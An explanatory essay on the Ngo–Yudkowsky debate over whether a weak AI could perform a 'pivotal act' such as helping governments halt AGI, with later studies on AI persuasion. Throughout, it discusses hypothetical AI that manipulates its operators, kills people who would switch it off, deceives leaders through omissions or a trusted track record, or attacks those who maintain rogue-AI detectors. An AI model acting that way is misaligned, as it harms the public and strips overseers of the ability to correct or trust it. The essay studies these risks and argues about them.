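# Could weaker AI help governments halt AGI? The debate between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

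## What is a pivotal act, and why did Yudkowsky think one was needed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across domains about as widely as humans, or more so. Some researchers fear that an AGI could pursue a goal its makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to stop. Alignment is the attempt to prevent this by getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. A pivotal act is a feat that uses an early AGI to stop later AGI projects from destroying the world.

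Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses the term, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on alignment. On 5 and 8 September 2021, he debated the subject in writing on the chat service Discord with Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, and several other researchers watched. MIRI published the transcripts that November, along with the participants' comments on each other's summaries.

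Yudkowsky began by saying that he thought alignment was extremely difficult. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the work at some point. Their central disagreement was about whether an AI can be strong enough to help prevent a catastrophe while still too weak to cause one.

Yudkowsky later asked readers not to call any one of his points the "main" argument. He explained that he had talked about whatever Ngo doubted, and that he would have discussed other things with someone else.

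### From the first AGI to the pivotal act

About ten minutes into the first conversation, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for thinking that someone would have to perform a pivotal act. In steps, they run:

1. AGI becomes possible, and then it becomes possible to scale it up to a dangerously superhuman level.
2. In the best case, only a very few actors have AGI for the next 3 months to 2 years. They are few enough that they could all decide not to scale it that far.
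3. After that, too many actors have the code, and any of them can destroy the world by turning up the system's intelligence.
4. Somebody therefore has to do something during those months that prevents the disaster. Yudkowsky knew of nothing that humans could do unaided. If there were such a thing, he said, people could go and do it now.
5. So the first developers have to use their AGI for the task, and they have to align it well enough that it does the task without killing everyone.

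He used "turning up" to mean running the same program for longer, on more chips. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero already worked this way, since it could search further ahead with more computing power.

Yudkowsky offered the figure of 3 months to 2 years as a judgement, without deriving it. The argument can still hold with a different number, as long as the technology spreads faster than anyone learns to make it safe. In a separate group chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he was less gloomy about the first few actors, who might prefer coordinating to destroying the world, than about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them. Even then he thought a year's delay was worth having.

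Ngo objected that the whole framing "builds in doom by default". If the world is lost unless one decisive feat saves it, then smaller measures count for nothing, however many there are. He expected early AGI to create great wealth and useful science first, in a world that would by then take the danger much more seriously. Yudkowsky expected that period to last less than five years. Ngo agreed to argue within the framing anyway, and the two never settled in the transcripts whether it was the right one.

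### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "melt all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI. An AGI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy every GPU, but do nothing else. He said he did not plan to do this. He used the example because he thought any pivotal act would need roughly as much power and be about as politically unacceptable.

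Yudkowsky himself pointed out an obvious defect in this plan. Machines loose in the open world run into many complications, and the AGI would need an enormous amount of alignment to deal with all of them the way its makers want. He had a different act in mind that would require less alignment and be just as unacceptable politically, but he did not name it.

This makes his estimate of the required power hard to check. He thought an AI would have to be noticeably better than humans at molecular-scale engineering before it could carry out a pivotal act. If some milder act would also work, the AI could be weaker and easier to align. Much of the rest of the debate is a search for such an act.

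### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo's first candidate for a pivotal act was having an AI make progress on alignment research faster than humans can. This seemed safer to him because the AI would be solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world. He added that an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he ranked both as more dangerous than designing tiny machines.

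Yudkowsky's reply reflected a general doubt that an AI could have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. He compared hoping for this to hoping for a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Steering and braking do not depend on a car's color, so training a system to drive red cars well will teach it the general skill, and it will be able to drive blue cars even if nobody wants it to.

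Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, which involved chipping stone tools and outwitting other people. It never selected for the ability to build nuclear reactors, yet the brains it produced went on to build them. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By his account, the economist Robin Hanson had expected in an earlier debate that AI would need separate training in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite, and GPT-3 turned out to be simpler in design and to generalise more than even he had argued.

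Yudkowsky thought separation was possible, and that someone with enough understanding could build a system that drives red cars but is helpless in a blue one. But he thought training was unlikely to produce such a system first, and he did not expect anyone to gain the necessary understanding in time.

### The work and the motive

According to Yudkowsky, the useful and the dangerous tasks both involve consequentialist cognition, his term for searching over possible actions for those that lead to a chosen outcome. The term is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics. A cat does a little of this when it adjusts its movements to catch a mouse, whichever way the mouse runs.

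Ngo tried to separate the search for plans from the danger by imagining an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations, while humans decide whether to carry them out. This AI reasons about how to reach goals but does not seem to pursue any. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but he asked what happens when someone describes the actual world to it as the hypothetical. The planner would then produce plans for the actual world without any change to its internal workings.

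To set motives aside, Yudkowsky imagined a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but if killing the people who might switch it off leads to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. On this view, the danger comes from the work itself, and it matters little what does the work or how it "feels" about it.

Soares made the same point with a laser analogy. A plan that reliably steers history towards a narrow target has to correct for disturbances, much as a laser beam would need refocusing in fog. A human trying to shut the AI down is one more disturbance. So the AI's makers want a plan that overcomes nearly every obstacle but still lets them stop it, which is an odd requirement and hard to meet by accident. Yudkowsky approved of the analogy.

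All of this applies most clearly to plans that would reshape the world. It is less clear how much applies to an AI that is only somewhat better than people at a particular kind of research, a case Ngo kept returning to. He asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs tiny molecular machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. That is a fair answer for molecular engineering, but it leaves Ngo's question open for weaker systems.

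### Ngo's case for less agentic AI

Ngo used "agency" to mean roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He thought humans have so much of it because of how they evolved. Our ancestors spent their time staying alive among rivals, and almost none of it doing science. Genes also carry very little knowledge, so every child has to relearn what its parents knew, which favours flexible, self-directed learners. Developers train AI differently, and Ngo saw no reason why it should have the same drives.

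He described a hypothetical AI trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It becomes very good at them, but it forgets what it is doing if left running for a month, because its training never rewarded a long memory. More generally, he expected that training on bounded tasks, which have a limited scope and a clear end, could produce systems better than humans at science but much less agentic. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from open-ended training, where an AI earns reward for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. In 2021 he thought a disaster from such training was a long way off.

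The record up to then gave Ngo some support. Systems far less general than people once thought necessary had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding. He expected the same in theorem-proving, programming and many types of scientific research.

He also compared an AI trained only to answer questions with a chimpanzee. Chimps are fairly intelligent but aren't adapted to doing science, and the AI would find it about as hard to apply its intelligence to influencing the world as chimps would to apply theirs to science. Beth Barnes, a researcher who commented on his draft, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seemed much closer to each other than chimp social life is to science. It is a good objection, because an AI that answers hard questions about people and institutions already knows much of what it would need to influence them.

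Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's work can make it safer, and that an AI which only studied data from a particle collider, without having run the experiments, would be meaningfully less dangerous than one doing active science. But he didn't see how anyone could use such an AI to save the world, and he asked Ngo which restricted set of questions would be enough to do that. At the end of their first conversation, Ngo had said he needed to think more about which pivotal acts he would defend.

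### The Riemann hypothesis

Ngo and Yudkowsky were closer on mathematics. A theorem-prover doesn't need to model the physical world, and a computer can check its proofs, so people don't have to trust the prover. Yudkowsky said on 5 September that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would by itself save the world, he would drop everything else to pursue that research. He thought a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising many patterns and searching widely.

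Later that month, commenting on Ngo's written case, Yudkowsky went further and said he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". The hypothesis is a famous unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He was not so fine with an AI designing molecular machinery that protein-built factories could make, because that, unlike a theorem, could lead to a pivotal act.

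On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo went through all 175,187 files without an error.

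Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) says it took patient prompting of a model that Anthropic had not released. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose the line of attack and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

An observation is evidence for one view over another only if the first view made it more likely. Ngo had expected superhuman theorem-proving well before dangerous agency, and Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed that this theorem might be proved before any catastrophe. The proof is therefore not evidence for either view over the other.

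The details don't help much either. Claude is a general-purpose system, very unlike the narrow mathematician that either man described, and Rubinstein even used a version of it to run the check. But Anthropic trained Claude on a great deal besides mathematics, so its other abilities don't show which ones would come from training on mathematics alone.

People still drew opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Yudkowsky expected the same methods to work on anything developers can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. This is compatible with his 2021 remark, since a warning has to come before the danger.

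Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agreed that leaps in AI research would soon follow, but thought it lucky that superhuman research had arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. Ngo had hoped for this order, but it only weakly supports his reasons, because Snider considers it a coincidence, given that the laboratories are also training their models for broad autonomy.

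A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that humans could not carry out alone but could carry out with an AI too weak to be dangerous. Ngo suggested that such an AI might help governments monitor AGI projects or might convince leaders to slow them down. Yudkowsky rejected both ideas, and in 2022 he wrote that no weak pivotal act exists.

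## What did Ngo propose, and how did Yudkowsky answer?

Ngo and Yudkowsky came to the subject of governments near the end of their second conversation, on 8 September 2021. Yudkowsky had just said that he could think of almost nothing decisive to do with an AI barely smarter than a human. The one exception was to have it build a fully aligned AI, and an AI that people could trust with that job would already have to be fully aligned. Ngo replied that they probably disagreed about geopolitics too, and he gave two examples of possible pivotal acts:

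- monitoring all potential AGI projects so well that the US and China could plausibly run a joint project, without either worrying that the other was racing in private
- providing "arguments/demonstrations/proofs" of the danger that are compelling enough to scare the key decision-makers into holding back progress

Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would not find either proposal pivotal enough. He did not describe how an AI would do the monitoring or produce the arguments.

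### Monitoring AGI projects

Yudkowsky replied that monitoring strict enough to work was politically infeasible, given how countries have behaved in the past. He said any monitoring they would accept would be too weak to prevent the end of the world once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI contributed little to this plan, and asked, "why not go do this now, if it's possible?" He also asked people not to try it now, because it "backfires badly", but did not explain how.

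Yudkowsky's question is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the plan has to wait for better AI, but better monitoring might be an answer. In Ngo's example, each government holds back because it cannot tell whether the other is cheating. If AI made secret projects easier to find, governments might accept agreements they would otherwise refuse because they had no way to check them. Yudkowsky judged what governments would sign by their past behaviour, and neither man discussed whether better monitoring tools could change what they would sign.

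### Persuading leaders

Yudkowsky equated "sufficiently compelling arguments" with superhuman manipulation, the ability to change people's beliefs or choices far more reliably than any human can, whether or not what they are told is true. He called this "just about the worst domain to try to align". One reason to agree is that an AI that could change a president's mind at will could also change the minds of the people in charge of it.

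Yudkowsky's reply addressed only arguments, although Ngo had also mentioned demonstrations and proofs. These could work quite differently. If an AI helps design an experiment that shows a risk, and other laboratories replicate it, nobody has to trust the AI's arguments. Ngo didn't insist on the difference either. In his written summary two days later, he described the proposal simply as persuading world leaders to restrict AI development.

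Ngo chose not to pursue the geopolitical argument. He said that he and probably Yudkowsky had more to contribute on how minds work, and that someone else might have much more to say about governments. He also felt less expert in geopolitics and thought public claims about it were more sensitive. Soares offered to cut sensitive passages from the published record, but Yudkowsky was reluctant, because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them.

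### "Hey Richard, go save the world!"

About an hour before this exchange, Yudkowsky had given an argument that covers both proposals. Ngo had asked about an AI that outputs only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. As an example of a safe planner with high-level output, he wrote a one-line computer command that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!"

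He then said he would ask of any serious proposal why the plan had been hard to find, since if people could have thought of it themselves, they could already be following it. He argued that if finding it meant understanding many complicated things about the world and steering accurately through them, the AI that found it was very dangerous unless it was steering exactly where its makers hoped. If finding it took less than that, the plan could not save the world. He had made a similar point on 5 September, when he said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock.

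Ngo answered that he had no particular plan in mind yet. An hour later he named two proposals, and Yudkowsky raised the same kind of objection as before. He argued that acceptable monitoring would be too weak, and that an AI able to produce sufficiently compelling arguments would be too dangerous.

### "There are no pivotal weak acts"

Yudkowsky stated the argument most categorically in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons he expected AGI to kill everyone. He required a weak pivotal act to use an AI that was "passively safe", meaning safe because it cannot do much harm, and to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He wrote that nobody had named such an act because none exists, and that there was no reason to expect one to exist.

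In steps, the argument runs:

1. Unless something stops them, other projects will build an AGI that destroys the world soon after the first developer could have done so.
2. People cannot stop those projects with the means they have now.
3. The people running those projects do not want anyone to stop them, and they are about as capable as those who would try.
4. Stopping them therefore takes an AI that can work out things its makers were not close to working out.
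5. An AI that can do this is not passively safe. It is safe only if its makers have aligned it.
6. So there is no weak pivotal act.

*AGI Ruin* contains an exception to the first step. Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, this would only delay the disaster, "unless computer hardware and computer software progress are both brought to complete severe halts" worldwide. A worldwide halt would therefore count as a solution. Ngo proposed ways a weak AI might help bring about such a halt, or at least a slowdown.

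The same list includes an example of persuasion by a weak AI. Yudkowsky imagined GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, posting scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. That is easy to believe of Twitter posts, but less obvious for private advice to a head of government or for evidence that a country's own scientists have checked.

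Yudkowsky also considered a case similar to a demonstration, in which researchers read a medium-strength AI's internal workings and discover that it is planning to kill everyone. He wrote that this would not teach them how to build a stronger AI that isn't planning to, and that if DeepMind then refused to run the system, Facebook would destroy the world two years later. The second claim assumes that the discovery would stop DeepMind and nobody else.

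Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team commented anonymously on each point in the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). One replied that such a discovery would "dramatically change" the conversation about AI risk, among developers and around the world. Neither view is based on a real case, and a leading laboratory might well conceal such a discovery.

### Does "humans can't do it" mean "only a dangerous AI can"?

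The second step is only that a pivotal act is beyond what people can do now, which is not enough to show that the AI would be dangerous. Ngo pointed out that AIs already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed.

Yudkowsky described a possible exception. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts how proteins fold far better than people could, and it is not dangerous. He said people could perhaps design tiny machines safely with an AlphaFold 3 if that turned out to be the same kind of problem, but he didn't believe it was.

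The argument therefore depends a good deal on its third step, that the people an AI has to stop are capable and will resist. An AI working on protein folding faces no such resistance. The step is plausible when one AI company tries to stop another. It is weaker when a government tries to stop a company, because a government has police, courts and control over the electricity supply. One of the DeepMind researchers went further and thought that only a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious AGI, while most of the world would support not building it. But the step is plausible again when one great power tries to stop another, which is the case Ngo's joint project was meant for.

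The fourth step also omits plans that people already know but cannot carry out. One example is inspecting every large data center in the world, which would take a great many trained inspectors who worked quickly and were affordable. An AI no smarter than a good inspector could help if it ran in thousands of copies and cost little. It would supply labor, and wouldn't have to discover anything that people were not already close to discovering.

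Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, suggested a related plan in the comments on Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). An AGI would help build detailed computer emulations of human brains. Thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers could then monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene before anything dangerous happened. This is not a weak pivotal act, since an AGI that can help emulate a human brain is probably far from weak, but the monitoring would need only the emulated human minds.

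However, a thousand fast copies of an AI can do more harm than one, especially if they work together. If people need that many copies to watch the world, they can't assume the whole system is as harmless as a single copy.

*AGI Ruin* also argues that people cannot make any pivotal AI output safe by checking it first. If people could foresee all the effects of a plan before carrying it out, Yudkowsky wrote, the AI that made it would be much weaker than humans in that domain. One of the DeepMind researchers disagreed, arguing that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Mathematics is the clearest case, since a computer can check every step of a proof that was very hard to find.

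The effects of a plan for dealing with China depend on how people react, so people can't check it the way they can check a proof. But some of the work in Ngo's first proposal produces results that people can check. If an AI reports a hidden data center at a certain address, an inspector can go and look. It's much harder to check a report that there are no hidden data centers, and a faulty or deceptive AI could do great damage by leaving one out.

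### A changing political climate

The question "Why not go do this now?" also assumes that what is politically impossible now will still be impossible when the AI arrives. Ngo expected the world to take the danger much more seriously by then.

Official concern did grow. *The Problem*, a later statement by MIRI that urges governments to halt development, mentions a US Senate forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It also cites a report for the State Department, in which the company Gladstone AI warned that losing control of general AI systems could threaten human extinction. The forum and the report support Ngo's expectation about attitudes, but they fall far short of an enforced halt.

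Ngo's proposals matter most when governments are nearly willing to halt AGI and a modest AI could supply what is missing, such as reliable monitoring. If governments become willing and able to halt AGI on their own, they don't need an AI for it, so a friendlier political climate doesn't automatically strengthen the case for a weak pivotal act.

### How other researchers judged the argument

The DeepMind researchers listed the claim about weak pivotal acts among the points that divided them most. Of the four whose comments were published, three agreed with the claim, each with a condition. One agreed if a pivotal act means a single, powerful, decisive action, another if it has to prevent any other AGI from ever existing, and a third "with caveats about cooperation". The fourth disagreed, and thought there might be technical solutions that don't require a highly capable general agent, or even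 any AI.

Their comments on related points are closer to Ngo's proposals. One said that narrow AI could help humans cooperate. Another thought that using an AGI to explain the risks, improve regulation or get people to adopt stronger restrictions would be better than using it to perform a pivotal act. These opinions are a line or two each, without a worked-out plan, so they show that specialists disputed the claim but don't refute it.

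The team also listed the questions it thought its disagreements depended on. One was whether AI systems will become useful for alignment and cooperation before or after they become capable of advanced deception. This is a better question than whether a pivotal act is beyond human ability, because a weak pivotal act is possible only if AI becomes useful enough before it becomes dangerous.

In his notes of 12 September 2021, Soares had similarly guessed that Ngo might accept that very powerful plans are dangerous but think weaker ones would be enough. Soares himself expected AI that relies on vast numbers of shallow, memorised patterns to be too weak to destroy the world or save it, though he admitted that such systems had already gone further than he expected.

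The fifth step can also fail if capable AI is easier to align than Yudkowsky thinks. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will have catastrophically different goals by default. He still finds this outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. If Shah is right, governments might be able to use stronger AI. They would then have much less need for a weak pivotal act, though this wouldn't show that one exists.

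### One act or many?

On 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about who had to prove what. Ngo said that he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and would often have to answer that "we can't rule out that X happens". Yudkowsky asked him to say instead where his knowledge, rather than his ignorance, gave him reason to think alignment should be doable. Ngo thought this was fair, but that the framing was partly responsible. He complained that it "builds in doom by default", since it leaves anyone who is unsure what governments will do with nothing to offer.

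Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to the framing for a different reason. In an earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he had argued that merely planning a pivotal act is harmful. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone else's GPUs, its rivals will fear it and race to beat it. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to break property laws and cross national borders, and its chief executive might worry that one of them will steal the AGI on a thumb drive.

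In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quoted the *AGI Ruin* passage on weak pivotal acts and agreed with its central claim, which he took as a reason why no actor should try to save the world alone. He proposed a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch considered the process safer and more practical than acting alone, but did not predict that it would succeed.

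Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" operating the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. This expands on his reply to Ngo that any monitoring strong enough to work would be politically unacceptable. That objection applies to Critch's example, because shutting down equipment in a country that hasn't agreed to it is an attack. A system that countries joined voluntarily would avoid the objection but wouldn't cover countries that stayed out.

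Other commenters discussed whether such a system could work technically. One, who wrote as "anonymousaisafety" and had worked on hardware and software systems, argued that careful design could make it very hard to hack. For instance, the central computer would accept only a few fixed types of message, and people would review each alarm. But even without being hacked, the system could fail to recognise a rogue AI. Another commenter replied that a detector that is too sensitive would shut down every computer, and one that is not sensitive enough would miss the rogue AI. The detector would need regular updates to stay accurate, and a rogue AI could attack the people who write them.

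Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to ruling out pivotal acts. He worried that involving many steps and participants would make a plan's flaws harder to see and slow down the most careful projects. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When the US Food and Drug Administration restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, it reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely overall.

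Bensinger thought that most of humanity's hope lay in a planned pivotal act, but another commenter put the chance that one would be the solution at only about 2–5%. That commenter also complained that the framing excludes gradual changes, such as a process that gets another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year.

How much such changes help in total depends on how the risk arises. Suppose, for illustration, that every reckless project has an independent 10% chance of destroying the world each year. With ten such projects, the world has about a 35% chance of surviving the year. With two, it has an 81% chance, and five years with two projects carry the same risk as one year with ten. Here, persuading eight of the ten projects to stop gives people much more time, but the danger remains unless they use that time to stop the other two or to solve alignment.

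## Does persuading governments require dangerous manipulation?

Yudkowsky answered Ngo's second proposal by equating sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation. Whether he was right depends on how the AI would change leaders' minds. It could do so in at least four ways, which neither man distinguished.

An AI could give leaders better arguments without saying anything false. It would have to know the subject well and explain it clearly, which good human analysts already do. Officials can check its facts and follow its reasoning, but omissions are much harder to notice, so a misaligned AI could mislead them using only true statements. Having another adviser argue the other side helps, as long as that adviser isn't a copy of the same AI.

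A weaker AI could also help produce a demonstration. This is an experiment or observed event that shows a risk and that others can check. Suppose an AI helps researchers design a test in which models deceive their operators. This takes research skill but little skill with people. The government's own experts can rerun the test, and they will probably find out if the AI faked the result. A misaligned AI could still steer researchers away from the most alarming tests, and rerunning the tests they did conduct would not reveal this.

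Leaders might instead trust an AI's advice because of its record, as people trust a weather forecaster without following the calculations. The AI would need to have been right more often than human advisers over many cases. Leaders could check those past cases, but they would need the record only for advice they couldn't check. A misaligned AI could therefore advise them well for years and then mislead them on the one question that matters to it. And no adviser can have a record of predicting whether AGI will destroy the world.

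Finally, an AI could manipulate leaders by exploiting their fears and loyalties and by influencing their sources of information. This would require a detailed understanding of particular people. The leaders could check almost nothing, because successful manipulation also distorts their judgement of whether they are being manipulated. It would give control of a government to the AI if the AI is misaligned, or to its makers if it does exactly what they want.

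Yudkowsky's reply is right about manipulation. It is also nearly right about advice that leaders trust because of the AI's track record, since they depend just as much on the AI's motives. It is wrong about a demonstration that other people have repeated. But these kinds of persuasion are harder to separate in training than in theory. If developers reward an AI for changing people's minds, it will learn whatever methods work, not just making true arguments.

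### One percent of the effort

Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar separation about an hour before they reached geopolitics, when Ngo asked about an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. He had in mind systems just intelligent enough to make plans and do research that people cannot. He didn't claim that the AI would see these as two activities. He said that moving around and thinking aren't fundamentally different kinds of action for humans either, but evolution has made them fairly separate inside us.

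Yudkowsky replied that 1% is lethal in a system that designs molecular machines. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about how to kill its operators. He also considered whether an AI could be good only at this kind of engineering, without being superhuman at manipulating people, and answered "Perhaps, but not by default".

Ngo suggested comparing the extra reward such an AI would get from starting to model humans with the extra reward from becoming a better engineer. If modelling humans earned it little, training would do little to develop the skill. Yudkowsky replied with his earlier example of human evolution, which never rewarded nuclear engineering but still produced humans who could do it.

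The strength of the reply about 1% depends on what the system can do with its ideas. An AI that can design molecular machines may need only one good idea to kill people, while one that writes briefing papers can do much less with the same idea. Governments have also long survived human advisers who spent more than 1% of their effort on their own agendas. Yudkowsky had said on 5 September that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

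Still, if copies of one AI do a million hours of work for governments, 1% is 10,000 hours, and the copies may all push in the same direction. Ngo's question also assumed a problem that has little to do with people. If the job is to persuade a president, the 99% requires the same skill as the 1%, which is understanding and influencing people. Designing an experiment is more like engineering, so Ngo's separation is more likely to work there.

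### Between one Eliezer and mind control

The same disagreement came up in 2022 in the comments under *AGI Ruin*. One reader praised the post's warnings but thought there were "tons of weak pivotal acts". For example, narrow AI, or an AGI barely above human level, could help the leading AI powers coordinate an emergency regulatory response. The reader accepted that it might be worth preparing for a world without weak pivotal acts, but did not think we should typically expect one.

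The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that he could coordinate the superpowers if they were willing, but they weren't, and more intelligence wouldn't make them willing except through mind control. An AI capable of mind control would be powerful enough to kill everyone if misaligned, so using it would not be a weak pivotal act.

The reader answered that mind control was too extreme, and that "levels of persuasion greater than one Eliezer but short of mind control" might be enough. People were already building narrow AI that wrote arguments to suit specific individuals, and the reader expected a substantially superhuman but still narrow version within five years. The reader argued that this AI wouldn't have to manipulate anyone, because showing the public that it existed would make a strong case for coordination, comparable to the case for various weapons treaties.

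The prediction runs to 2027, and large experiments have since tested much of it.

### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

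In the average condition, the AI moved opinion 9.4 points further than the control. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Tailoring the arguments to the person, which the reader had emphasised, added less than one point. Telling the model to supply many facts worked better. Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but 29.7% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations were wrong, compared with 16.0% on average.

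Part of the study shows what can happen when developers reward persuasion. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For the open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had asked for falsehoods. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive.

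The same method made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. This supports the reader's view that an AI can be very persuasive but weak in other ways.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with skilled humans. The experiments above did not make this comparison. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the results for political opinions.

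| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was therefore about 50% larger than that of the elite debaters. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

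The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI persuades more by supplying facts quickly than by exploiting psychological weaknesses. However, participants could hardly tell when the facts were wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

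Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both AI and human persuaders after about four and a half months.

So the middle range that the reader described exists. At least in writing, AI now persuades better than the best people it has been tested against, but it is nowhere near mind control. The systems that beat the debaters were general-purpose chatbots, so the prediction of a narrow persuader was only partly right. Their lead was four to six points, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is "substantially" superhuman.

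AI beat the debaters some months before it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, though the proof was a far greater feat. Some people had expected superhuman persuasion to come long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has shaped humans both to persuade and to resist persuasion.

### From survey volunteers to heads of government

None of this shows that AI could talk a president into halting AGI. The participants were online volunteers who gave a stranger or a machine 15 minutes of their attention. They could move a slider without consequences, but a president who restricts a profitable industry makes enemies. A president also has staff who will argue back, some of them with AI of their own.

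Knowing about an issue offers only a little protection against AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively much. Firm opposition may not offer much protection either. Of the participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But the most knowledgeable people in these samples were still ordinary members of the public, and an average over thousands of them is weak evidence about one particular leader.

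In other respects the experiments may understate what AI could do. Most of the effect of one conversation fades, but a leader whose office uses AI every day would have many. The AI also needn't speak to the leader at all. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that it could influence the leader's allies and constituents, and what they all read on social media. A government that distrusts its AI and checks everything it says will be slower than its rivals.

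*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a dangerous AI wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than people. It could pick one or more ambitious humans and help them take over a country, as some people have done without AI. The essay also reports an opposing view that societies notice new methods of gaining power and adapt to them. Both effects seem real, but the experiments didn't measure either one.

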